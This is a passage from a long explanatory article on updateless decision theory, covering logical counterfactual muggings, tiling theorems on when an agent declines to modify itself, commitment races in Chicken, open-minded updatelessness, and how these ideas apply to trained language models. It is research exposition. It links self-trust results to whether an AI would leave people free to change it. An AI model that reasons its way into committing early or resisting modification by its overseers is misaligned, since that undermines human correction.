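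Demski replied to the first commenter that full updatelessness may be incompatible with logical induction. He told the second that it was unclear how much an agent should think before choosing its policy.

These replies question whether an agent that is still learning mathematics can evaluate the offer properly, but they do not show that the offer is bad. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage apply to agents with consistent preferences, which an inductor's early prices do not guarantee. If the value of the same payment under those prices depends on how the agent calculates it, the agent might accept or reject the change for no good reason.

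The argument also does not determine which early self should do the binding. In the prime-number wager, an agent that had ruled out 5 as a factor but not yet tried 7 would bind its later self to refuse, whereas after ruling out 7 as well, it would bind its later self to pay. Expected-utility reasoning gives each self a reason to bind later selves, but it does not show that a later self should follow a policy that an earlier self would have chosen and did not choose.

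An agent can also want to change itself without having a bad decision rule. Suppose a predictor threatens to destroy everything the agent values unless it turns itself into some other agent. Almost any sensible agent would comply. Demski suggested a narrower test, under which an agent is reflectively inconsistent if it regrets the decisions that will follow from *foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation*. Calculating a digit is normal operation, so an agent fails this test if it wishes, before calculating, that it would still pay afterwards. An agent that gives in to the threat does not necessarily fail.

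One critic of updateless choice accepts that an agent must be completely updateless if it makes every decision by maximising expected value and never wants to change, but doubts that real agents work like this. They look more like collections of rules of thumb that survived some selection process. That process might produce limited forms of updatelessness, and people's desire to punish wrongdoers even when it does no good may be an example.

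### Choosing a successor program

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* suggested that the agent spend a short, fixed time using its inductor's early prices to choose a successor program. If the agent has time to consider the third program in the table above, it should choose that one. The commenter admitted that nobody knows what the best successor looks like in general, and that finding out may be the task of decision theory.

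Garrabrant had reached a similar idea from the opposite direction. He used "son of X" for the agent that an agent X would turn itself into if it had the chance. The son of a causal decision theorist, for example, takes one box in a Newcomb problem that begins after the change. Garrabrant disliked analysing agents this way because one has to work out what X will become before working out what it will do. He also thought that anyone with a good reason to favour the successor would describe it directly, rather than as the son of something else.

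He then argued that logical updatelessness amounts to the same thing:

1. An agent can't ignore all computations when it chooses a policy, because choosing is itself a computation. It can only limit how much it computes.
2. It uses whatever it can work out within the limit. The policy tells it how to respond to the results of harder computations.
3. A single program can carry out those harder computations and then select the action, so choosing the policy is the same as choosing a program.
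4. The updateless agent is therefore the program that a limited agent would choose to run once it had more computing power. This is the limited agent's son.

If this is right, any agent that gains computing power and can rewrite itself will become updateless from the point of view of the earlier self that did the rewriting. The result still depends on how that earlier self makes decisions, just as causal and evidential agents differ over when to take the pill.

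A commenter asked why it matters that X's successors are hard to analyse. The commenter argued that if we trust X's decisions, we should trust its decision to become something else, and if we don't, we are in trouble anyway. This seems right for an agent that judges programs well, but an agent that relies on prices from an inductor's first few days could choose a terrible successor. The risk may be greater here than in policy selection, which also locks in an early choice but makes it from a short list of policies. A search over all programs includes many more bad ones that the early prices might overvalue.

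Giving the agent longer to choose brings back the trade-off that policy selection faces. One suggestion in the discussion of Garrabrant's post was to make the stopping day adjustable and try to prove that the agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if that day is late enough. Such a proof might show what researchers would gain by finding the right day, though it would not identify which day that is.

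### When does a decision rule preserve itself?

*In Defense of Open Minded UDT* points out that no known theorem established that an updateless agent would never want to replace itself, so nobody knew whether the theory was reflectively consistent. The claim seems obvious because such an agent already follows the policy it would have chosen. Demski and colleagues offered some first theorems in 2025, which they describe as mathematical sketches.

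Demski and colleagues start by defining trust between two agents, or between one agent at two different times. The first agent trusts the second if, given the opportunity to modify the second in a specified range of ways, it would not prefer to do so. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves to keep them. The name compares the agent's successive selves to identical tiles covering a floor. The researchers hope results about tiling will eventually help explain when people can trust an AI, and when an AI will leave people free to change it.

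In the model, some of the agent's actions are modifications, which force it to respond to a certain observation in a certain way. Each modification has a counterpart that looks the same from the outside but doesn't change the agent. For example, a robot might only pretend to rewire itself with a soldering iron.

They then examine both versions of Dai's theory: the original UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, and the revised UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy.

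Fairness is the only assumption needed to show that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. A problem is fair if a policy's value depends on the agent's outward behavior and not on whether the agent modified itself to behave that way. Any policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it.

Demski and colleagues don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single choice and never has to trust a later decision. They want a result that meets the *Vingean principle*, which they take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. The principle requires a theory of trust to allow for an agent that can't predict what its successor will do. As Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators*, it is easy to trust someone if you can anticipate everything they will do, but you rarely can.

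UDT 1.0 is more promising in this respect, since it chooses one action at a time and can be uncertain about the rest. But it may fail to coordinate with itself, like the agent that took 10 when it should have taken 20 after either toss. Another theorem rules out this failure by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. UDT 1.0 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, but only because the theorem assumes the agent already thinks well of its decisions. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

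### A theorem about unpredictable choices

Their main theorem replaces this assumption with several others. Let o be what the agent observes now, and o′ another observation it might make. The theorem assumes that:

- A modification changes the agent's response to one other observation, and can't force the agent to make further modifications.
- Forcing the response b on o′ is worth the same as performing the modification's harmless double when b was already the response to o′.
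- The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 on o′, even if it doesn't know which action that means.
- The agent is certain that UDT 1.0 will choose the same action on o′ as it would if it were looking for the best *pair* of actions, one for o and one for o′.
- If the agent supposes that it will choose its part of the best pair on o′, without knowing which action that is, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew the best pair and carried it out.

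The proof compares modifying the agent with leaving it alone:

1. Suppose the agent considers forcing itself to do b on o′. This is worth the same as a particular pair of actions, the harmless double on o and b on o′.
2. The best pair of actions is worth at least as much as this one.
3. By the last assumption, the agent expects to do at least as well as the best pair if it chooses well now and makes its part of the best choice on o′.
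4. It is certain that it will make that choice on o′, because it will be following UDT 1.0.
5. Leaving itself alone is therefore worth at least as much as the modification.

This agent does not have to know what it will do on o′, so the theorem comes closer to the Vingean principle. But the agent must know exactly how good its future choice will be, or else overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. They consider it almost a violation of the principle. The proof also requires the agent to estimate its own estimates, and the framework they cite for doing so without contradiction is not computationally feasible. (An appendix proves a variant, which they like less, in which learning one of its actions never changes what the agent thinks it should do elsewhere.)

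These are still the first published theorems of their kind for updateless decision theory. Earlier work on tiling mostly concerned agents that reason by proof. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he has lost interest in that approach because results about probabilities seem strong enough and the solutions they need look less suspicious.

### Agents that go on learning mathematics

The 2025 theorems do not cover agents that gain logical knowledge. Every expected value in them comes from a single fixed prior that obeys the laws of probability, so they can't represent an agent that is uncertain about a digit of pi on day 100 and knows it on day 1,000. Demski and colleagues acknowledge this and set out conditions that they conjecture would allow a similar theorem for bounded agents.

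They begin with how such an agent ought to act in a mugging with a biased coin. The bias is equally likely to take any value, and the agent watches 20 practice tosses before the real one. The stakes are the usual 100 and 1,000. If the predictor asks what the agent would have done *after the same practice tosses*, the agent should use them as evidence. After 20 heads, the probability of another head is 21/22, so paying has an expected value of −50 and the agent should refuse. After 18 heads and 2 tails, the probability is 19/22, so paying has an expected value of +50 and the agent should pay.

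The predictor might instead give the reward with a probability equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, averaged over all possible results of the practice tosses. The agent should then pay even after 20 heads. Refusing in that one case would save it about 4.5 on average but lose it about 24 in rewards. In both versions, the agent should use exactly as much of the evidence as the predictor does. Diffractor's rule for logical facts is similar.

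If an agent treated its calculations like the practice tosses, it would act on the results unless it had a good reason not to, so its bad early beliefs would do less harm. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to build such an agent, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when the agent learns by thinking.

They suggest treating the inductor's whole price list as the observation. The difficulty is that a statement listing every price is far longer than any statement the inductor has priced so far. Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work, proposed a way to assign prices to these long statements as well. His *Bayesian Logical Induction* has two main requirements:

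- If the inductor supposes that tomorrow's price list will be Q, it must give each statement the price that Q gives it.
- Today's price for a statement must equal the average of its possible prices tomorrow, weighted by how likely each price list is.

If "the digit is odd" costs 50 cents today, for instance, the inductor might expect it to cost either 2 or 98 cents tomorrow, with equal probability. Tomorrow's price change then counts as ordinary conditioning on a new observation, which an updateless agent needs in order to plan for it. An ordinary logical inductor does not provide this.

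Eisenstat's requirements are not enough. An inductor can meet them by being certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's, so that it considers any change in price impossible. The agent also has to know what its actions would lead to, given each price list. Martín Soto proposed that an inductor that believes a general statement should give matching prices to its particular instances, including very long ones. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some set of requirements like these would allow UDT 1.0 to preserve itself while it learns. Demski and Soto had already specified a version of updateless decision theory for logical inductors in 2023, but it was "not a very good one" and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

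In *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), Demski reports a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he considers an incremental improvement. The first paper treated modifications as a special kind of action that always works. The second gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This change makes the account of modification more realistic, but it doesn't allow the agent to learn mathematics.

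An anonymous follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to go further. Its agent faces the same decisions repeatedly and learns from the rewards how much each pair of actions is worth. If the agent underestimates the value of its future choice by ε, it can overestimate the benefit of modifying itself by at most ε, because the error does not grow over the steps of the proof. In one version of the argument, the agent tries every pair of actions infinitely often, but less and less frequently. The average error then tends to zero, so in the long run the agent has, on average, no reason to modify itself.

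These proofs still need independent checking. Even if they are correct, they do not settle the dispute over the logical coin. The agent uses prices *from the same round* to compare modifying itself with leaving itself alone, so it never weighs its beliefs on day 100 against its beliefs on day 1,000. The theorem also leaves open what happens when a successor has its own inductor.

In February 2026, Demski was still looking for his next tiling theorem. In *Coherent Care*, he argues that updateless decision theory can find the best procedure for each problem in a broad class, but gives no single procedure that is best for all of them. An agent using the theory must supply a prior, whereas one using causal or evidential decision theory needs only its present beliefs. Demski considers this a real drawback, because somebody has to decide which mathematical truths the prior should include.

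## How much to learn before committing

The choice of which mathematical truths to include in an agent's prior determines how much the agent learns before it commits to a policy. An agent that deals only with nature should learn whatever it can without giving anything up. But learning can leave an agent worse off when it deals with predictors or with other agents like itself, and researchers disagree about which facts it should ignore in those cases.

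### Why free information usually helps

I. J. Good, a British statistician, published the standard argument for learning first in 1967. An agent has to choose an action a without knowing the state of the world, s. Before it chooses, it can make an observation, e, at no cost. If it doesn't look, it expects

max_a Σ_s P(s) × U(a, s),

the expected utility of the action that is best by its present beliefs. If it looks and then takes the action that is best by its updated beliefs, it expects

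Σ_e P(e) × max_a Σ_s P(s | e) × U(a, s).

Looking at e never lowers the agent's expected utility, because the agent could always ignore e and do what it would have done anyway. Looking raises expected utility if some possible observation would change the agent's choice for the better, as when the agent calculates a digit before an ordinary bet on its parity.

The proof assumes that the agent's payoff, U(a, s), depends only on its action and the state of the world, not on what it *would have done* after a different observation. It also assumes that P(s) stays the same whether or not the agent looks. The theorem therefore covers only cases where nobody responds to how the agent's actions depend on what it learns, and Nesov's predictor does respond. An updateful agent expects 450 from the wager if it can't calculate the digit, and nothing if it will have calculated it by the time the predictor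 asks, so it would pay up to 450 to stay ignorant.

### Soto's trade-off

Soto (2024) argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that learning and commitment unavoidably conflict. Knowing the trillionth digit of pi might prove useful in ways the agent can't foresee. But once the agent lets its actions depend on the digit, the self that finds it even and the self that would have found it odd no longer act for each other's benefit. The same conflict arises over the tenth digit, Fermat's Last Theorem and every other fact the agent could learn.

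Soto thinks that learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If how the agent decides depends on the facts it has learned, its behavior already depends on them, and others can take advantage of that. Otherwise, the agent's early beliefs have settled the decision in advance, which is updateless choice again.

Soto qualifies this in a footnote, noting that an agent that could foresee every situation it will face could have both benefits. If the digit were useful only for answering a television quiz question, the agent could commit to calculating it there and forgetting it immediately afterwards. Or, if the digit were harmful only in Nesov's wager, the agent could commit to paying in that wager and use the digit everywhere else. That is how the agent that knew it would face a bet and a mugging could choose a program that did well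 in both.

The difficulty comes from situations the agent has not foreseen, for which it needs a general rule. Suppose it expects one such situation. With probability u, the situation will be a bet where using the digit gains 100. Otherwise it will be something like Nesov's wager, where being the kind of agent that uses the digit loses 450. Using the digit then has an expected gain of 100u and an expected loss of 450(1 − u), so the agent should use it only if u is above 9/11 (about 0.82). Two agents with different early beliefs about u can adopt opposite rules. Neither can improve its estimate without learning more, and it may not know whether that learning is safe.

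Soto's claim grew out of his 2023 work with Demski on updateless choice with logical inductors. In his CV, Soto lists a technical report from that project, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, written with Demski and Alex Appel, and describes the outcome as new algorithms. One reader of the report describes a framework in which a population of participants together improve a data structure that the agent then uses to make decisions.

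Soto and Demski had some ideas for reconciling learning with commitment, but Soto says their framework made the trade-off look more fundamental, because it left open what the agent should update on. This free parameter plays the same role as the function f in policy selection. Soto acknowledges that failing to solve a problem is only weak evidence that nobody can. He relies more on the argument that any rule for choosing which facts to update on must either use those facts or ignore them.

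### Does an updateless agent need to avoid information?

Soto's post portrays an updateless agent as scared to learn anything beyond its prior. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed functional decision theory with Soares, objected in the comments that this misdescribes updateless choice. He argued that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it reacts to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. He allowed one exception, for when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something, and he thought the punishing agent would have to lose by doing so.

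Yudkowsky is right about the mugging, where an agent can calculate the digit, use it in ordinary bets and still pay. In general, if others respond only to an agent's policy, extra information can't hurt an agent that chooses its policy as a whole, because the information only gives it more policies to choose from.

Soto accepted all this and said he had caricatured the updateless agent for illustration. He restated the trade-off as a choice about whether to let an action depend on a fact. The agent has to use its prior to make this choice, before it knows whether the dependence will help or harm it, and no rule makes the right choice for every prior. Agents with different priors may therefore adopt conflicting policies.

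Another reader suggested designing a decision theory under which no information is hazardous. An agent that notices it would rather not know a fact could take this as a sign that its later self will mishandle the fact, and commit that self to handling it better. Soto replied that only complete updatelessness would rule out all such cases, and that a completely updateless agent relies on its early beliefs forever.

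The reader was surprised that the theory could lead to predictably bad results. Soto answered that the results are not predictable from the agent's prior, according to which its policy always looks best. He shares the intuition that an agent with a prior worth trusting should maximise expected value according to that prior. But he doubts that any prior can deserve that much trust in a complicated world, especially one with other agents.

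### A commitment race

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each hopes that the other will swerve. Each of them can insist or yield, with these payoffs (the agent's own comes first):

| | The other yields | The other insists |
|---|---|---|
| The agent yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| The agent insists | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the agent thinks the other will insist with probability q, whatever the agent does, then insisting is worth 4(1 − q) and yielding is worth 3 − 2q, so it should insist if q is below ½.

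The game changes if a driver can commit to insisting and the other driver can find out. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, quote a 2019 post, *The Commitment Races problem*, which says that the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. The other driver can then only yield or crash. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit early, before thinking much about the other. Such situations are called commitment races.

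Suppose the agent initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the other driver has made no commitment and would yield to anyone who has, and a 20% chance that the other driver has already committed to insisting. Assume that two drivers who never commit will both yield.

| Policy | The other has not committed (0.8) | The other has committed (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to insisting at once | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
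| Never commit; yield | 3 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Look first; commit only if the other has not | 4 | 1 | 3.4 |

Under the agent's early beliefs, committing at once is better than never committing if the chance that the other driver is uncommitted exceeds one half. Looking first is better still, as Good's theorem would suggest. But an uncommitted driver might foresee that the agent will look first and give way to a commitment, and so commit itself. If the chance of this is k, the value of looking first falls to 3.4 − 2.4k. The same foresight also lowers the value of never committing, so committing at once is the best policy if k is greater than 1/12.

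An agent that thinks k is even 10% will therefore commit without looking. If the other driver has the same beliefs, it also commits, and both get 0. Each thought there was an 80% chance that the other was uncommitted, but the other had committed by the same reasoning. Each would have realized this with a little more thought, but had decided that thinking more was dangerous.

Soto stresses that an agent can learn about another without observing it. Predicting what the other driver will do means roughly simulating them, and even thinking about the game's incentives reveals something about what they will do. A commitment race is therefore a problem of logical updatelessness as well as a race to act first. The agent that commits after less reasoning comes first in *logical time*, even if it acts later by the clock.

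One commenter doubted that updateless agents could race to commit, since an agent that calculates its decision is only finding out what it was always going to decide. Soto agreed that there is already a fact about what each algorithm will do. But neither agent knows that fact while it is reasoning, and an agent may believe that its own choice makes a certain response from the other more likely. If it thought the other's choice was independent of its own, it would have no reason to hurry.

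Another commenter proposed a policy that discourages bullies. The agent offers to cooperate, but if it finds that the other driver has committed to insisting, it insists too with probability p. With the payoffs above, the committed driver then gets 4(1 − p) on average. If p exceeds ¼, this is less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. With p just above ¼, carrying out the threat reduces the agent's own expected payoff against a committed driver only slightly, from 1 to just under 0.75.

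This works against a driver that foresees the policy and shares the agent's view of what cooperation means. Soto points out that the other driver may have its own idea of a fair outcome and a policy of punishing anyone whose idea differs too much. Whether the threat helps the agent depends on the agents' beliefs about each other, so the agent still needs a good prior. He also doesn't expect greater intelligence to remove the problem by itself. Improving at Go makes it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of oneself, and better reasoners are also better at finding ways to take a little more than their share.

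An agent can try to protect itself by becoming unpredictable, such as by using a random number that no opponent could calculate. This keeps others from exploiting its policy, but also from rewarding it. One commenter on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* observed that an agent that thinks too much may be so hard to predict that it misses chances to cooperate.

### The most uninformed decision

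Demski had described much of this in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* in 2019. On his account, an updateless agent wants the option of choosing first in every game, so that everyone else has to react to its policy. It has the advantage over updateful agents because it can bully them or refuse to respond to bullying. But two updateless agents are in "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

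Each agent then has to make a harder choice in less time. An agent that decides whether to insist or yield in response to each of ten possible facts about the other driver has to compare 1,024 policies, rather than just two actions. Yet it also wants to finish choosing before the other agent does, and to be simple enough for the other to predict.

Demski compares two updateless agents to two people who write their decisions on slips of paper without looking at each other's. Agents with other decision theories may also have to choose at the same time, but they can use what they have learned about how others behave, which updateless agents deliberately set aside. He concludes that two agents need some kind of learning, at least about mathematics, to reach a good *equilibrium*, a pair of policies where neither agent would gain by changing only its own.

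Learning about each other may not lead agents to a good equilibrium. They usually learn by playing a game many times, in reality or in imagination, which turns a single game into a repeated one. The folk theorem shows that repeated games have very many equilibria, some of them terrible for everyone.

It is also hard for two agents to agree on what to ignore. A single agent asking what it would have chosen before the coin landed consults only its own prior. Two agents that each set aside some of what they know have no reason to set aside the same facts. One might ignore a single digit of pi and the other most of arithmetic, and each would then honour a deal that the other had never considered. They could agree on what to ignore only by learning about each other.

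An example from a reader in the comments shows how a better reasoner can lose. The reader, a human, plays Chicken against an updateless agent that reasons by proof and has much more computing power. The reader would not swerve. The agent would simulate the reader, find that out and conclude that it had better swerve. It could refuse to swerve only if it did not treat the result of its own calculation as settled. With the payoffs above, its extra computing power would leave it with 1 and the human with 4.

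Other commenters thought that there could be no best player of such games, because the best policy depends on the opponent. It is best to yield to a driver that always insists, but to insist against one that insists only when it expects the other to give way. The two kinds of driver may look identical until a crash, and an agent that can't tell which it faces has to decide based on how likely each one is.

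### Observations but not computations

One way to stop the race is to be updateless about observations and updateful about computations. A commenter under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* called this the natural place to draw the line. The agent would pay when the wager was on an ordinary coin and refuse when it was on a digit of pi it had calculated. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It would do badly in worlds full of wagers on logical coins, but the commenter saw no reason to expect many of those. Demski had also leaned this way in 2019, though he was uncomfortable treating the two kinds of uncertainty so differently.

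Soto made two objections. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that there is no sharp boundary between statements true because of what they mean and statements true because of how the world is. If so, there may be no sharp boundary between computations and observations either. An agent that reads a digit of pi from a calculator's display observes a physical event but learns a mathematical fact. It would be strange for the agent to pay after reading the digit but refuse after calculating it.

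The commenter thought one could draw the line by how the agent is built, counting whatever arrives through its sensors as an observation and whatever it works out internally as a computation. Another reader added that the two differ in principle, since unlimited computing power would remove all uncertainty about mathematics but not about the world. Both replies show that a designer could draw a line, but neither explains why the agent's payment should depend on which side of it the calculator falls.

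Soto was willing to suppose that all the agents that matter draw the line in the same place. His stronger objection is that an agent that updates on its computations can work out that another agent has committed to insisting, and will then yield. This would do no harm if everyone else also updated on computations, but others may expect to gain by committing before they have thought. Soto granted that wagers like Nesov's would be rare, but he thinks bargaining can create equivalent situations, because each side's demands depend on what it expects the other to accept.

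The commenter asked for a realistic bargaining case in which logical updatelessness helps, since the examples seemed only to show it causing disasters. Soto ran out of time to give one. He did respond to the suggestion that an updateful agent could commit itself where it saw the need. He said the agent would have to choose the commitment before it had thought much, so the commitment might be a bad one. The commenter was willing to accept some losses.

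In Chicken, those losses are limited. An agent that always finds out what the other will do and gives its best response gets at least 1, while an agent that commits hastily gets 4 if the other yields and 0 if they clash. The case for drawing the line here is therefore strongest when a clash would be very harmful and the agent has little idea how many others have already committed.

### Updating on everything

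According to Soto, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann wants to drop talk of counterfactuals and have agents update completely, the opposite of a fully updateless theory. Such an agent doesn't have to decide what to leave out when it updates, but it gives up the 450 that a payer expects from each mugging.

Such an agent can still be consistent. Many philosophers favour *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts what its later selves will do and plans around it. A sophisticated agent knows before the mugging that it will refuse to pay after heads, so it never plans to pay and never departs from its plan. A commenter pointed out that academics usually count this as consistency over time.

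Wei Dai replied that the agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could before the toss, so it is not reflectively consistent even though it keeps to its plans. Soto uses a similar test, under which a decision theory is stable if an agent using it never acts differently from an otherwise identical agent that can commit itself. His critic thought this begged the question, because someone who accepts sophisticated choice will want a separate reason to regard instability as a fault. Someone deciding what sort of agent to build has such a reason.

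*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) presents a theory of choice that does not assume the agent can carry out every relevant computation. Demski has since said he would like similar long-run guarantees for a less updateful agent. In *Coherent Care*, he argues against naively updateful theories but leaves room for some forms of updating.

Soto describes a huge range of partly updateless theories between the extremes, which differ in the facts they update on. They can't all be ranked from less to more updateless, since an agent might ignore coins but use digits, while another does the reverse. Soto doubts that any simple rule picks out the right facts, although an agent might notice that certain kinds of thinking are usually safe. Diffractor's attempt at a rule allows an agent to use whatever the predictor holds fixed, but the agent has to know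 how the predictor reasons.

### Revising the prior for new possibilities

An agent may fail to conceive of a possibility, which is different from giving it a low probability. Macé and colleagues compare becoming aware of such a possibility to discovering a crucial rule halfway through a board game. They worry that a commitment race could push an early AI system to commit before it has conceived of something important. A *closed-minded* updateless agent would keep its old policy even after conceiving of the new possibility. An *open-minded* one works out what its prior should have been if it had conceived of the possibility from the start, then follows the policy that this revised prior ranks best among those still available.

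They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which a predictor moves first and Alice sees the move. A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy and yields if she would insist whatever it does. A "crazy" predictor insists whatever her policy is. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she yields to a predictor that insists, and nothing if the predictor yields. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, always insisting is worth −10c and yielding when the predictor insists is worth −1. Alice should therefore commit to always insisting only if c is below 1/10.

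Now suppose Alice has never thought of the crazy type. She plans to always insist and expects the predictor to yield, but it insists too. The surprise makes her think of the crazy type, and she decides that her prior should have given each type a probability of ½. Under this prior, insisting is worth −5 and yielding is worth −1, so she yields.

A normal predictor can exploit an open-minded Alice by insisting in order to surprise her, so that she loses 1 when she could have lost nothing. A closed-minded Alice is immune to this trick but crashes into every crazy predictor. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always be both optimal by its revised prior and safe from such exploitation. They consider a compromise in which Alice keeps an open mind unless that would make her exploitable. In this game she would then insist and lose an expected 5, so they prefer the open-minded agent, even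 though it is sometimes exploited.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that any means of revoking a commitment gives up some of the commitment's value. Macé and colleagues replied that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value in the relevant sense when it learns of a new type of opponent. Their reply is convincing if the revised prior is the right standard. Judged by the old prior, which left out the crazy type, the agent would give up expected value. Soto thinks open-mindedness helps to identify which partial commitments look reasonable given what people know today, but does not remove his trade-off.

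Macé and colleagues leave logical uncertainty for later work. Under a natural extension of their rule, an agent that calculates a digit keeps its prior of ½ and pays, because it had already considered both parities and so has not conceived of anything new. But an agent that learns a new principle for setting priors could revise them. In the wager on the first digit of a tower of 2s, an agent that had never heard of Benford's law would refuse to pay. After learning the law, it could revise its prior and pay, without using its knowledge of the digit itself. This would correct some bad early beliefs while preserving the benefit of commitment, if the agent could reliably separate general principles from facts about the case in hand.

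### The same coin every week

*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (published by Demski in August 2024 as *In Defense of Open Minded UDT*) makes a broader case for revising the prior. Demski imagines a predictor that asks for 100 every week, forever, based on the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid 10,000 for each week in which the agent would have paid the 100. By the original prior, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski suspects that many people who would pay in the first week would feel foolish by the hundredth, particularly if the predictor had used a digit of pi instead of a coin.

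He supports this intuition with an example he calls Lizard World. Suppose the agent's prior assigns probability ½ to living on Earth and ½ to living among lizards, who reward anyone whose policy on Earth is updateful. If the reward is large enough, an updateless agent on Earth refuses every mugging, however much evidence it has that it isn't among the lizards. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, but a broad prior will contain many such possibilities, and they may prevent the agent from acting on what it learns.

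One commenter replied that any agent could suffer from a strange prior. It might believe that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples. Demski agreed but thought the problem was worse for updateless agents, because evidence never weakens a strange hypothesis's influence on their choice of policy.

Demski considers a condition called *Eventual Learning*. At time t, the agent chooses updatelessly from the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time must advance without limit as t grows. For example, an agent might always judge its policies by the beliefs it had at half its present age. If it learned the result of the coin toss in week 50, it would pay from week 50 to week 99 and then stop. The agent gets some of the benefit of commitment but does not repeat an early mistake forever. Demski offers the condition as an illustration and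 doesn't insist that every rational agent must satisfy it.

He also sketches a justification for paying only some of the time, crediting suggestions from Garrabrant and Diffractor. He treats the two versions of the agent, one for each result of the toss, as parties to a bargain. Each starts with 500, and the predictor comes five times. The parties choose the number of payments that maximises the *product* of their final wealth, which is a standard solution for bargaining problems.

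| Number of payments | Wealth of the self that pays | Wealth of the self that gains | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 400 | 10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | 300 | 20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | 200 | 30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | 100 | 40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 50,500 | 0 |

An agent that maximised average wealth would pay all five times. Under the bargain, the agent pays only twice, and it would still pay only twice if the prize were 1,000. Demski admits that the analysis is loose, because in a single mugging the self that pays gains nothing and so has no reason to enter the bargain. The payment would have to be part of some larger agreement. A bargain like this might also limit the influence of Lizard World, because the lizards demand too much from everyone else.

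Suppose an AI should use human beliefs as its prior, and its designers have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. The AI could find out which is correct, but if it were updateless about this question, it would keep compromising between the right prior and the wrong one. The designers would surely want it to update. Demski thinks people are in a similar position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

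A commenter objected, much as Soto had, that an agent can't tell in advance which updates are safe, because others could punish it for updating on "which beliefs I endorse" just as they could for updating on a digit. Demski was willing to assume that nobody does this, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sensibly when somebody did. In the weekly mugging, he thought an agent could get some of the benefits of both approaches by paying a limited number of times. The commenter answered that someone with five cakes can eat some and keep the others, but still can't both eat and keep any one of them. The analogy describes the compromise accurately but doesn't show that it is a bad one.

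### Agreements between selves

Nesov has suggested that the agent could rely on many limited agreements among agents that know different things, rather than on one policy for everything. Suppose that O knows a certain digit of pi to be odd, E "knows" it to be even, and U knows neither. E matters to U, for whom the digit could still be even, and U matters to O. So even if O thinks E doesn't exist, O can take E's interests into account through U, without having to pretend that the digit might be even.

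On this view, choosing how much to forget means choosing which more ignorant agent to bargain with. The agent might bargain with a self that doesn't know the trillionth digit, but not with one that doesn't know 1 + 1 = 2, because a self that ignorant could hardly work out a sensible policy. A commenter on Demski's defence similarly described many local commitments, and added that a good commitment should remain open to further rounds of coordination as the agents become more capable. An agent that throws out its steering wheel in a game of Chicken rules out such further coordination.

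A more recent comment under *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a March 2026 post about trades between parties that never interact, extends the idea to separate agents. The commenter thinks updateless choice is a good way to exploit coordination that already exists, as it does among the possible selves of one agent, but doesn't help agents that have never considered one another to start coordinating. In the commenter's view, those agents have to begin taking some new computation into account, which means updating on it.

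The commenter imagines this computation as a contract that several parties allow to influence their behavior. Each party decides whether to sign based on its values, before it knows exactly what the contract will require. The contract can then updatelessly choose a policy for all the signers, depending on who has signed. An agent would thus be updateful when deciding which contracts to join and updateless when carrying them out.

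Two uncommitted drivers in Chicken could use such a contract to reach 3 each, if both were willing to think long enough to find it. A driver that considered even this much thought dangerous would commit first, and the contract would come too late. Sceptics under the same post also objected that there are too many possible partners in such trades to model, and that they would want incompatible things. This is less of a problem for an agent dealing with its own earlier self, which it knows well. But in Nesov's wager, the self that finds that the digit is even still pays 100 and receives nothing in return, so it needs a reason other than its own gain to care about the agreement.

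## What follows for AI systems that are trained and then reason

An agent in these puzzles usually has a prior, a list of policies to compare and source code that a predictor can read. A language model, the kind of system behind today's AI assistants, has none of these in the same form. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until its outputs score well in training. When someone uses the model, it often writes out its reasoning before it answers or acts. Nobody explicitly picks a prior or a policy, so it isn't obvious that the puzzle arises.

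Some of this applies to trained models. The weights fix how likely the model is to give each output for each input, so they amount to a policy with some randomness. A predictor with a copy of the weights doesn't need readable code, because it can run the model on an input the model hasn't actually received. Without the weights, a predictor can still estimate the model's output from its past behaviour, which may be accurate enough for a wager like Nesov's.

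The prior's counterpart is harder to identify. The closest match may be the situations, or *episodes*, on which developers train the model, because these determine which behaviour scores well on average. Training would then resemble choosing a policy beforehand, and reasoning at run time would resemble the calculation that follows. This is an analogy rather than an experimental finding, and it works only for some kinds of training.

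### When training would reward paying

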